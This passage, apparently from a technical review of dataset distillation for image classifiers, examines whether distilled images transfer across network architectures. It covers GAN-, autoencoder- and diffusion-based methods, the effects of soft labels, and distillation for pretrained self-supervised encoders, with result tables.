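H-PD more than recovered the accuracy GLaD lost on ConvNet, but it beat GLaD by only 0.6 points on the unseen networks. Most of the extra accuracy was specific to ConvNet, so the gap between ConvNet and the unseen networks was almost as large as with free pixels. The later, freer layers may let the images fit ConvNet again, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test this. With distribution matching, however, H-PD helped the unseen networks slightly more than ConvNet (2.2 points against 1.7).

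### Generators that have never seen a photograph

GLaD's images could transfer better because they look more like photographs, or because the generator's layers make some pixel patterns hard to produce. Cazenavette and colleagues separated these explanations by repeating the distillation with an untrained generator with random weights. The table gives the average accuracy of the unseen networks. The ImageNet column covers five subsets at 256 pixels.

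| What is optimised | ImageNet, gradient | CIFAR-10, trajectory | CIFAR-10, gradient | CIFAR-10, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 29.5 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 22.6 |
| Latents, untrained generator | 34.5 | 27.1 | 26.6 | 22.8 |
| Latents, trained generator | 34.4 | 28.0 | 26.3 | 23.8 |

On ImageNet, the untrained generator did as well as the trained one. Generators trained on pictures of Pokémon (34.3%) or human faces (34.0%) also came within half a point. In these experiments, the latents began as random noise, and each generator gave the finished pictures a distinct texture, more like a mosaic or painting than a photograph.

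Realism therefore can't explain the gain on ImageNet. The gain must come from the generator's structure, probably because even random layers of this kind produce coherent shapes more readily than pixel-sized static. This supports the view that fine pixel patterns tie images to one network. It is stronger evidence than natural-looking images could provide, because it separates the effect of restricting the images from the effect of making them realistic.

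The CIFAR-10 results vary more between distillation methods. The untrained generator provided 3.0 of the 3.9 points gained with trajectory matching, but only 0.2 of the 1.2 points gained with distribution matching. Gradient matching hardly gained from either generator.

A generator trained on ImageNet was trained on far more photographs than a ten-class subset contains, which could give GLaD an unfair advantage over methods that use only the subset. The untrained generator used as a control matched it with gradient matching at 256 pixels, so the extra data apparently contributed nothing in that setting. On CIFAR-10, the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so GLaD used no outside data.

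### Realistic images are not enough

A year before GLaD, *Synthesizing Informative Training Samples with GAN* (Zhao and Bilen, 2022) showed that realistic images can be poor training data. Zhao and Bilen generated CIFAR-10 images with BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time, and trained ResNet-18 on them. It reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 93.4% when trained on the real training set.

They then used GAN inversion, searching for latents that would make the frozen BigGAN reproduce each real training image as closely as possible. Accuracy rose to 82.9%. Their own method, IT-GAN, starts from these latents and optimises them by distribution matching. A second loss keeps each generated image close to its real counterpart in the features of random networks, because otherwise the separately trained batches would drift towards the same average. IT-GAN reached 85.7%. On CIFAR-100 the three scores were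 45.2%, 55.0% and 60.1%.

In most of these experiments, ConvNet guided the optimisation and ResNet-18 was the test network, so the extra information carried over to another architecture. But IT-GAN keeps one latent for every real image. This saves storage because a latent is smaller than an image, but it doesn't reduce the number of training examples. With tens of thousands of images, there is much less pressure to fit each one to ConvNet than with only ten images.

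*Dataset Condensation via Generative Model* (2023) likewise reports that GAN-generated images train networks about as well as randomly selected real ones. A generator alone produces ordinary training images, so the matching loss is needed to make them unusually informative.

### Changing the generator's weights

Zhao and Bilen kept their generator frozen partly because earlier researchers had found it difficult to train one that gives useful images for random latents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *DiM*, train it anyway. They begin with ordinary GAN training on the dataset, then add a second term to the loss:

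$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert m(\mathcal{S}) - m(\mathcal{T}_b)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a batch of generated images, $\mathcal{T}_b$ is a batch of real images with the same labels, and $m$ is a network that gives each image a score for every class. In each epoch, DiM draws $m$ at random from a pool of networks. After the last epoch, it distributes the generator itself, which makes new images while the user's network trains.

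Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Dataset Distillation*, also match features from a middle layer of $m$, to preserve texture and shape. They give these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 10 images per class:

| Method | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRePo | 65.5 | 57.7 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| DiM | 66.2 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 66.7 | 71.6 | 68.0 | 67.4 |

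The gap has disappeared, and every other network now beats ConvNet. The networks that Li and colleagues used for matching included ResNet-18 but not AlexNet or VGG-11.

These results say little about portability, however, because "10 images per class" means something different here. DiM counts how many images the network processes in each pass, and it can generate new ones every time. A plain GAN with no matching loss reaches 62.7% on ConvNet by this count, more than twice the accuracy from 100 random real images. The likely reason is that the network sees far more than 100 different pictures. With a large supply of real images, ResNet-18 overtakes ConvNet too, so DiM's result needs no special explanation. (DiM's abstract gives even higher scores for ten images per class, 72.6% for ConvNet and 75.1% for ResNet-18, but its table lists the 72.6% under 50.)

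A generator has a practical advantage because it can be trained once and used for every dataset size. Trajectory matching, by contrast, needs about 8.3 hours of new optimisation to go from one to ten images per class.

### Matching inside an autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a small code and a decoder that reconstructs the image from that code. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2022), in *Dataset Condensation with Latent Space Knowledge Factorization and Sharing*, learn the codes together with several tiny decoders, then combine codes and decoders in different ways to get many images from few numbers.

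Duan, Zhang and Zhang instead use the ready-made autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They encode all the real images once, then run gradient, distribution or trajectory matching on the codes, using a ConvNet that takes codes as input. The decoder runs only at the end, so no gradient passes through it. In the main version, called LatentDD, a code takes up a twelfth of the storage of an image, so they keep 12 codes for each image another method would store.

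On the bird subset, with storage for one image per class, trajectory matching in this space gave 52.9% on ConvNet, 57.8% on ResNet-18, 53.0% on VGG-11 and 39.6% on AlexNet. All four scores are far above GLaD's. But twelve images per class are much better than one, as Duan and colleagues' own controls confirm:

- Codes of randomly chosen real images, with no distillation at all, gave ConvNet 32.4%, slightly more than GLaD's 32.2% with trajectory matching.
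- With one code per class instead of 12, trajectory matching on codes gave ConvNet 33.6%, against 35.8% for pixels. The other two matching methods lost about a point each.
- IDC, a form of gradient matching that stores several small thumbnails in the space of one image, raised ResNet-18 to 40.2%, from 14.8% with DSA. It uses no generator or autoencoder.

Duan and colleagues call their images relatively robust to a change of architecture. Showing that the latent space is responsible would require comparing equal numbers of images on other networks, but they made that comparison only on ConvNet. They also leave the decoder out of their storage figures, reasoning that it is public and works for any dataset.

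### Running time and memory

GLaD is slow because every step passes through a large generator. It also needs a lot of memory, which Cazenavette and colleagues reduce by running the generator twice. The first pass makes the images without recording the intermediate results. They then compute the gradient for the pixels, clear the memory, and run the generator again to pass that gradient back to the latents. This saves nearly 2 gigabytes per image at 128 pixels but doubles the generator's share of the running time.

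Duan and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics card, for the bird subset at 256 pixels and one image per class:

| Matching method | Pixels | GLaD | LatentDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 h 34 min | 15 h 15 min | 1 h 59 min |
| Distribution | 10 min | 55 min | 1 min |
| Trajectory | 7 h 3 min | 11 h 48 min | 2 h 14 min |

The trajectory times exclude the training runs on real data, which take another 16 hours for pixels and 50 minutes for codes. At 10 images per class, GLaD took almost five days with gradient matching and exceeded the card's 24 gigabytes of memory with the other two methods.

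GLaD's published tests at that size cover only gradient matching and distribution matching. In what Zhong and colleagues list as a cross-architecture test, GLaD raised average accuracy on five ImageNet subsets by 3.5 points with gradient matching and 1.3 points with distribution matching. Most of the 3.5-point gain comes from two subsets on which the pixel results varied by about 8 points between runs.

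GLaD works with any generator that gradients can pass through. *Distill the Best, Ignore the Rest* (2024) describes LD3M as keeping the same scheme but replacing StyleGAN-XL with a modified version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model.

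## Distilled images sampled from diffusion models

GLaD still computes a matching loss in a ConvNet and backpropagates it through the generator. Several later methods skip that step and generate the images with a diffusion model, so no classifier affects the pixels. If distilled images depend on a network only because they were matched inside it, these images should work equally well in any network.

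A latent diffusion model works on the compact codes of an autoencoder. During training, it takes the code $z_0$ of a real image and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows. A network learns to predict the noise from $z_t$ and a class label or caption. To draw a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps, and decodes the result into pixels.

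### Starting from cluster centres

*D4M* (Su, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses the text-guided model Stable Diffusion. It encodes all the real images of a class and sorts the codes into clusters, one for each distilled image. It then adds noise to each cluster centre, uses the model to remove the noise with the class name as a prompt, and decodes the result into a 512-pixel picture. Without the cluster centres, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet at 10 images per class falls from 27.9% to 15.6%.

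Su and colleagues also tried reintroducing a network by optimising the finished images to match ResNet-18's batch-normalization statistics, much as SRe²L does. With labels from a ResNet-18 teacher, this lowered ResNet-18's result by 4.3 points, ResNet-50's by 3.8 and ResNet-101's by 1.9. The matching seems to have damaged the images for all three networks. If it had made them specific to ResNet-18, the other two networks should have lost more than ResNet-18 did.

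D4M still uses a classifier for the labels, since a trained teacher supplies new soft labels at every epoch. These are the accuracies on ImageNet at 50 IPC, in percent, for the same images with labels from three teachers:

| Student | ResNet-18's labels | MobileNet-V2's labels | Swin-T's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.2 | 47.6 | 27.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 21.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.4 | 49.8 | 26.4 |
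| Swin-T | 58.1 | 58.9 | 38.1 |
| ViT-B | 45.5 | 50.4 | 34.2 |

The transformer Swin-T does better than ResNet-18 with every teacher, which is encouraging for portability. But replacing the ResNet-18 teacher with Swin-T halves ResNet-18's score, so the results still depend on a classifier's architecture even though the synthesis doesn't.

### Typical images that differ from one another

Gu, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation via Minimax Diffusion*, start from DiT, a diffusion model built from a transformer and trained on ImageNet. Left alone, DiT draws realistic but repetitive pictures, such as the heads of golden retrievers and the outsides of churches. Random photographs vary more but put less emphasis on what is typical of a class. Minimax fine-tunes DiT to get both properties, by adding two objectives to its ordinary training:

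$$\max_\theta \min_m \sigma(\hat z, z_m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta \max_d \sigma(\hat z, z_d).$$

$\theta$ stands for DiT's weights, $\hat z$ is the code it is producing, $z_m$ are the codes of recent real images, $z_d$ are codes it produced recently, and $\sigma$ is the cosine similarity. The first objective pulls the new code towards the real image it least resembles, and the second pushes it away from the generated image it most resembles. Pulling towards the average real image instead made the pictures too alike. On ImageWoof, a dataset of ten dog breeds, that version lowered accuracy at 50 IPC from 51.0% to 47.1%, while the two minimax objectives together raised it from 51.0% to 56.3%.

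The next table compares ImageWoof images that have ordinary hard labels. ConvNet-6 has six blocks, and ResNetAP-10 is a ten-layer ResNet with average pooling. Gu and colleagues also used ResNetAP-10 to distil the IDC images.

| IPC | Network | Random photographs | IDC | Plain DiT | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ConvNet-6 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| 10 | ResNetAP-10 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
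| 10 | ResNet-18 | 27.7 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 37.6 |
| 100 | ConvNet-6 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 61.1 |
| 100 | ResNetAP-10 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| 100 | ResNet-18 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

Minimax has the best score in every row. Gu and colleagues note that ConvNet-6 and ResNetAP-10 usually differ less on Minimax images than on real ones, which they attribute to Minimax not using a matching network. At 100 IPC, the difference is 3.4 points with Minimax images and 7.2 with real ones. But it is only 2.9 points with IDC, which optimises its pixels using ResNetAP-10. So a method can have a small gap on this test even if it uses a matching network and its images are unrealistic.

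### Steering the sampler with a classifier

Most methods from 2025 onwards steer the sampling without changing the diffusion model's weights. At each step, they add the gradient of a score to the predicted noise. *MGD3* (2025) steers towards the modes of each class, which are the main groups of similar images in latent space, and needs no classifier.

Influence-guided diffusion (IGD), also from 2025, again uses a network, favouring images whose training gradients resemble those from the full dataset. *Information-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Dataset Distillation* (2025) replaces this signal with estimates of how varied the images are and how much information they carry about their class. It describes its method as better than IGD for small distilled sets but worse for large ones. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026) instead generates a pool of images with Minimax and selects from it by difficulty.

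Chan-Santiago and Shah (2026), in *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation*, use a classifier more directly. They found that diffusion models repeat themselves. When they split 50 DiT images per class into five groups, a classifier trained on one group recognised 94.7% of the images in the others, on average. Their method, LGD, therefore builds the set in stages of ten images per class. At each stage it trains a classifier $\theta$ on the images so far, then steers new ones towards a high value of

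$$S(x,y) = \ell(\theta, x, y) - \omega\,\ell(\theta^*, x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\theta^*$ is a classifier trained on all the real data, and $\omega$ is 0.5. The score is high when the current classifier gets the image wrong and the fully trained one gets it right. With LGD, the 94.7% falls to 57.7%.

This looks like a recipe for images that suit one network. Chan-Santiago and Shah checked by changing the guiding network, on ImageNette at 50 IPC with hard labels:

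| Guiding network | ConvNet-6 | ResNetAP-10 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-6 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ResNetAP-10 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 83.6 |

The home advantage $h$ is between 0.5 and 1.4 points for the three pairs, and between −0.1 and 0.6 at 100 IPC, which is about the size of the variation between runs. With trajectory matching on CIFAR-10, it was 8 points or more between two ConvNets that differed only in normalization. A classifier's gradients seem to reduce portability only slightly when the generator limits what they can change. However, ImageNette is easy, and home advantages generally shrink in sets as large as these.

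Using a classifier doesn't clearly improve results. On ImageWoof at 50 IPC, MGD3 beats IGD on ResNet-18 (63.9% against 62.0%) but loses to it on ResNetAP-10 (59.4% against 62.7%). LGD reaches 65.1% on ResNet-18 and 62.5% on ResNetAP-10.

### Redrawing images that are already distilled

Xia and colleagues, who blame freely optimised pixels for poor transfer, start from images that an older method has already distilled. Their method, DIVER, encodes each distilled image as $z_0$, adds a moderate amount of noise, and has DiT remove it under the guidance of the class label. During the middle steps, when most of a picture's content forms, it also pulls the code back towards the distilled image:

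$$\hat z_{t-1} = s(\hat z_t, t) - \gamma\,\sigma_t\,(\hat z_t - z_0).$$

Here $s$ is the ordinary denoising step, $\sigma_t$ is the noise scale at that step, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. DIVER needs no training and no access to the original dataset, and takes about 2.5 seconds per image.

Xia and colleagues tested it mainly with ResNet-18, three small convolutional networks and a vision transformer, none of which had taken part in the distillation. The table gives average accuracy on unseen networks over five ten-class ImageNet subsets, at 1 IPC with hard labels:

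| Matching method | Pixels | GLaD | DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 19.6 | 21.6 | 25.5 |
| Gradient | 20.3 | 21.9 | 25.1 |
| Distribution | 17.7 | 19.6 | 22.8 |

Random guessing would score 10%, so these are still poor classifiers, but DIVER's gain is two to three times GLaD's. However, with trajectory-matching images at 10 IPC, DIVER lowered ConvNet's accuracy by 7 to 16 points on five of six subsets. On the sixth, ImageNette, accuracy rose from 20.7% to 34.3%, but the 20.7% baseline is suspiciously low, since Gu and colleagues got 54.2% by training ResNetAP-10 on ten random photographs per class.

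One experiment separates the effect of encoding and decoding the images from that of the diffusion model. On ImageMeow, a subset of cats, ConvNet scored 37.1% when trained on trajectory-matching images at 10 IPC, and the unseen networks averaged 16.1%. Encoding and decoding the images without the diffusion model changed these scores to 31.6% and 21.8%, and the full method gave 28.3% and 26.7%. The gap therefore shrank from 21.0 points to 9.8 and then to 1.6. The decoded images still look abstract, so the first reduction came from losing fine detail and owed little to realism. GLaD's results with an untrained generator had suggested the same.

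Another set of controls tests whether the distilled images still matter once DiT has redrawn them. On ImageFruit at 10 IPC, the unseen networks averaged 18.9% accuracy when trained on the trajectory-matching images and 29.8% when trained on the same images after DIVER. Images that DiT generated without any distilled images gave 23.4%, and random photographs put through DIVER gave 21.7%. DiT alone therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the gain, and the rest depends on what the distilled images contain. They evidently hold information about the classes that other networks can use once the ConvNet-specific patterns are gone.

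Redrawing lowers accuracy when the images are already realistic. With MGD3's images for ImageNette, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 51.7%. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to information lost in the encoder and to the randomness of the diffusion process.

### Random photographs under the same recipe

Realism doesn't seem to explain why realistic distilled images work across different networks. If it did, random photographs should work at least as well, since nothing is more realistic than a photograph.

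Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested many methods on ImageNet in *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation*, using the same training recipe and the same ResNet-18 teacher for the soft labels. Their results at 50 images per class include two methods that optimise pixels, SRe²L and EDC. EDC uses several networks and starts from crops of real photographs.

| Network | SRe²L | EDC | RDED | Minimax | D4M |
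|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.2 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48.1 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.3 | 59.6 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
| Swin-V2-T | 55.3 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| ViT-B | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

Results from the two transformers give some support to the realism explanation. ViT-B scores 3.5 points higher than ResNet-18 when trained on D4M's images, but 1.8 points lower when trained on SRe²L's. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SRe²L's images are too alike for a transformer to learn from. However, EDC's optimised images do nearly as well as the diffusion models' images, and slightly better on Swin-V2-T.

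ResNet-18 reached 61.8% when trained on random photographs with the same kind of labels, more than with any method in the table. The seven-network comparison doesn't include random photographs, but *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) has results for three ResNets under a similar recipe. At 50 IPC, ResNet-18 reached 57.2% on random photographs, ResNet-50 64.2% and ResNet-101 62.1%. ResNet-50's lead over ResNet-18 was 7.0 points on these photographs, compared with 5.8 on D4M's images, 4.6 on Minimax's and 7.6 on SRe²L's. Within this family, the realism of the images makes no visible difference to how well they transfer between networks.

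The effect of a better training recipe can also be mistaken for an improvement in the images. SRe²L originally scored 46.8% on ResNet-18, and Zhong and colleagues got 55.2% with a better recipe. Xia and colleagues report that DIVER raises the same 46.8% to 54.0%, but they took the lower figure from an earlier paper, so some of their gain may come from training. The gains from guided samplers are uncertain for a similar reason. At 50 IPC, IGD, LGD and MGD3 all score about 60% on ResNet-18, which is well above plain DiT's 52.9% but no better than random photographs under the recipe of Zhong and colleagues.

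### The same images without a teacher's labels

In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on the same ImageNet sets with hard labels, fixed soft labels and repeated soft labels. For fixed soft labels, a teacher network labels each image once. For repeated soft labels, the usual choice in this line of work, the teacher labels every new crop or mixture of images during training.

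| Images | Hard, 10 IPC | Hard, 100 IPC | Fixed soft, 10 IPC | Fixed soft, 100 IPC | Repeated soft, 10 IPC | Repeated soft, 100 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe²L | 2.8 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 30.9 | 61.4 |
| D4M | 5.7 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 51.5 | 34.2 | 62.1 |
| Minimax | 6.3 | 25.5 | 18.0 | 48.2 | 33.9 | 61.7 |
| RDED | 14.3 | 44.4 | 19.3 | 44.9 | 32.1 | 58.6 |
| Random photographs | 5.1 | 40.9 | 20.0 | 55.7 | 28.8 | 62.9 |

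At 100 IPC with hard labels, D4M beats SRe²L by 12 points but trails random photographs by nearly 14. With repeated soft labels, all three are within 1.5 points of one another. Dey and colleagues found that accuracy with such labels depends mostly on how long the network trains, and hardly on which images are used. *DD-Ranking* (2025) reports that even a network trained on random noise with soft labels scores well above chance. The results for seven architectures, and those for D4M's three teachers, are therefore weak evidence about the images themselves.

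Hard-label tests are more informative, but their results conflict. In tests by Gu and colleagues on ImageWoof, Minimax beat random photographs at every dataset size, but here it scores 15 points below random photographs at 100 IPC. The thousand classes here may explain the difference. Minimax was developed for small subsets of ImageNet, and according to *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness*, it needs several separately trained diffusion models to cover the full dataset.

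### Very small sets

With only a few images per class, optimised pixels can still give higher accuracy than diffusion samples, even on networks that weren't used to make them. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Zhong and colleagues, ResNet-18 trained on D4M's images reached 13.4% at 1 IPC, where guessing would give 10%, and 34.7% at 10 IPC. Zhong and Liu had got 37.2% and 48.9% from ResNet-18 with trajectory-matching images made using ConvNet. The recipes differ, but only D4M had the advantage of a teacher's labels.

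D4M catches up as the sets grow. In Su and colleagues' own results for ConvNet on CIFAR-10, D4M is 9 points behind FRePo at 10 IPC (56.2% against 65.5%) and about a point ahead at 50. They acknowledge that D4M is weak at 1 and 10 IPC.

A teacher's labels can also erase the advantage of optimised pixels. On Tiny ImageNet at 10 images per class, Dey and colleagues trained a ConvNet with hard labels and got 20.1% accuracy from trajectory-matching images and 6.9% from random photographs. With fixed soft labels, both sets gave 26.1%. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) found that the choice of teacher matters too. On ImageWoof, labels from a teacher trained for only ten epochs worked better than labels from a fully trained one at 1 image per class, but the fully trained teacher was better at 10 or more.

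On larger photographs, by contrast, optimised pixels lose on unseen networks in DIVER's 1 IPC results while winning on ConvNet, sometimes by a wide margin (40.7% against 19.4% for trajectory matching on the ImageYellow subset). On ImageWoof at 10 IPC, IDC and Minimax are level on both ResNets. *CaO2* (2025) also finds that generated images beat carefully selected photographs, especially in small sets. Since the photographs are more realistic, the generated images are probably more useful there because they are more typical of their class.

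### What the generator has already seen

DiT was trained on all of ImageNet, so when a method uses it to "distil" a ten-class subset, the generator has already learned from every photograph in that subset and from about a hundred times as many others. On ImageWoof at 10 IPC, ResNet-18 scores 34.7% when trained on images from plain DiT, with no distillation, and 27.7% when trained on random photographs. Minimax adds another 2.9 points. At 100 IPC, plain DiT is 2.6 points behind the photographs, so this prior knowledge helps most when there is room for only a few typical images.

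To test whether DIVER depends on a generator that has seen ImageNet, Xia and colleagues tried it with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. With trajectory-matching images for ImageNette at 10 IPC, the accuracy of unseen networks rose from 20.7% to 26.5% with Stable Diffusion, 33.1% with SiT and 34.3% with DiT. They conclude that the method doesn't necessarily rely on leaked data. But the gain with Stable Diffusion was less than half the gain with DiT, and it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the training data and how much to the model's design.

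GLaD's control with an untrained generator can't be repeated with diffusion models, because an untrained one can't turn noise into a picture. The pretraining data also limit which datasets a method can be used on. DiT generates only ImageNet's classes, so Zhong and colleagues could not run Minimax on CIFAR-10. To handle other classes, *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* fine-tunes DiT for 400 epochs on each new dataset, while D4M needs only the name of the class.

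## Images distilled for pretrained vision models

Most of the evaluation networks discussed so far started from random weights and had to learn everything from the distilled images. Engineers often download a large vision model instead, freeze its weights, and train only a small classifier on its output. Images fitted to those weights can work for anyone who uses the model, as with the AlexNet that Wang and colleagues used. But there are many such models, and images made for one may not work in another.

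In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) tested this with four pretrained models, or encoders. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture, and EVA-02 to fill in hidden parts of pictures. All four are vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B), so they differ much more in their weights and training than in their architecture.

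### Matching the gradients of one layer

An encoder $\phi$ turns an image into a list of features, and a matrix $W$ with one row per class turns the features into class scores. Only $W$ trains. At each distillation step, the method draws a new random $W$, computes the classification loss on a batch of real images and on the synthetic images, and adjusts the synthetic images to lower

$$1-\cos\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right).$$

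This is gradient matching applied to a single layer, and Cazenavette and colleagues call it linear gradient matching.

Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, show that this gradient has a simple form. When the entries of $W$ are small and random, the classifier gives each of the $C$ classes a probability close to $1/C$, whatever the image. With equal numbers of images per class, the gradient for the row of class $c$ is then approximately

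$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_c} \approx \frac{C-1}{C^2}\,\big(\bar\phi_{\text{other}} - \bar\phi_c\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_c$ is the average feature list of the images in class $c$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{other}}$ is the average over all the other images. The method therefore matches differences between class averages, much as distribution matching does. Using this formula in place of the random $W$ hardly changed the results. With images distilled for CLIP, the average accuracy over the four encoders was 64.3% with the formula and 64.9% with random draws.

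The images will not transfer unless their features also point away from the other classes in a second encoder, but the optimisation checks this only in the first.

### How the images are built

Cazenavette and colleagues found that gradient matching alone gave images that were overfitted to one encoder. Their first remedy is to store each image as a pyramid of nine pictures $P_r$, from 1×1 to 256×256 pixels. They enlarge every level to full size, add the levels together, and squash the sum into the normal range of pixel values:

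$$X = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{256}(P_r)\Big).$$

Optimisation starts with the single-pixel level and adds a finer level every 200 steps, so broad shapes form before fine detail. A fixed transformation of the colour channels is meant to keep the encoder's colour biases out of the images. Each step uses ten copies of every synthetic image, each with its own random flip, crop and noise, and matches the gradient of all the copies together.

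They removed these parts one at a time on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, at one image per class. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four encoders used for distillation:

| Version | Same encoder | Three unseen encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.2 | 77.8 |
| No colour transformation | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| No pyramid | 85.7 | 67.1 |
| No augmentation | 68.6 | 33.3 |

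Without the pyramid, accuracy falls by 1.5 points on the original encoder and by almost 11 on the others. The finest level of the pyramid contains every pixel, so the pyramid can produce any image that free pixels can, and it only changes which images the optimisation finds. It restricts the images less than GLaD's generator does, but still removes much of the dependence on one network.

### Accuracy for each pair of encoders

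Each row of the next table is the encoder used for distillation, and each column is the encoder used for evaluation. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, then on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, both with one image per class. Slow data loading limited the full ImageNet runs to three augmented copies.

| Distilled with | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.9 / 63.0 | 80.8 / 56.4 | 83.8 / 59.7 | 61.6 / 39.5 |
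| DINO-v2 | 77.0 / 54.1 | 91.5 / 75.0 | 86.8 / 65.4 | 78.8 / 60.0 |
| EVA-02 | 75.5 / 55.5 | 86.4 / 65.9 | 89.0 / 70.3 | 67.7 / 51.8 |
| MoCo-v3 | 65.6 / 41.4 | 86.6 / 66.9 | 82.3 / 57.2 | 83.4 / 63.2 |
| All real images | 92.5 / 78.7 | 95.2 / 83.0 | 94.1 / 81.7 | 89.4 / 76.5 |

These scores are far above those of networks trained from scratch, mostly because of the encoders. With one random photograph per class, the four encoders average 64.3% on ImageNet-100. Using the centroid photograph, the real image whose features lie closest to the class average, raises this to 80.6%. The distilled images reach 87.2% when the same encoder is used throughout.

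Cazenavette and colleagues made this comparison only within a single encoder. Xia and colleagues later chose centroid photographs with one encoder and trained classifiers on another, which gives a baseline for every pair of encoders on ImageNet-100. The distilled images beat the photographs in eight of the 12 cross-encoder pairs, but the photographs are slightly ahead on average (78.5% against 77.7%). Distillation's 6.6-point lead on its own encoder therefore disappears on the others.

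The average hides large differences between encoders. Images distilled with DINO-v2 beat the photographs by 3 to 7 points on all three other encoders. Images distilled with CLIP lose to the photographs by 4 points on DINO-v2 and 13 on MoCo-v3.

Xia and colleagues' method, statistical flow matching (SFM), does better. It computes the class averages once from the whole real dataset, so the target no longer changes with each batch. With ten augmented copies, it averages 82.2% over the 12 cross-encoder pairs and scores below the photographs only between CLIP and MoCo-v3, in both directions.

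Some of the accuracy lost when distilled images move between encoders may come from a coding error. Xia and colleagues built on an early version of linear gradient matching that added noise with a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, which brightened every synthetic image during distillation. They corrected this in SFM and distilled again with EVA-02. Accuracy on EVA-02 barely changed (from 88.9% to 88.6%), but accuracy on MoCo-v3 rose from 70.5% to 76.6%. As with normalization layers, a brightness error that has little effect on one network can lower accuracy on another.

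The advantage over photographs also shrinks as the sets grow. With DINO-v2 as the source and EVA-02 as the target, linear gradient matching with one augmented copy beats random photographs by 18 points at one image per class. At ten images per class it leads by half a point (85.5% against 85.0%), while SFM still leads by 3.4 points.

Transfer is worse when the classes are hard to tell apart. On a set of 200 bird species, DINO-v2 reached 51.7% accuracy with SFM images made for MoCo-v3, compared with 64.4% using one random photograph per species. MoCo-v3 reached only 43.7% on these birds after training on all the photographs, so it is a poor guide to what the images should contain.

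An encoder's weaknesses can show up in the images distilled with it. In the Spawrious dataset, each of four dog breeds appears against its own background during training, and the test images swap the backgrounds between breeds. A classifier built on DINO-v2 classifies 78% of the test images correctly, compared with 36% for one built on MoCo-v3. Images distilled with DINO-v2 show dogs, while those distilled with MoCo-v3 show little except the backgrounds. Cazenavette and colleagues did not train a DINO-v2 classifier on the images distilled with MoCo-v3, which would have tested whether those images pass on MoCo-v3's reliance on backgrounds.

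### Does transfer follow similarity?

Cazenavette and colleagues measured the similarity of two encoders $A$ and $B$ by mutual nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ images $x_i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each encoder's feature space, $N_A(x_i)$ and $N_B(x_i)$. The alignment is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(x_i)\cap N_B(x_i)|}{k}.$$

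The comparison uses only the neighbour lists, so the two encoders can have different numbers of features. CLIP and MoCo-v3 are the least similar pair (0.18), and DINO-v2 and EVA-02 are the most similar (0.39).

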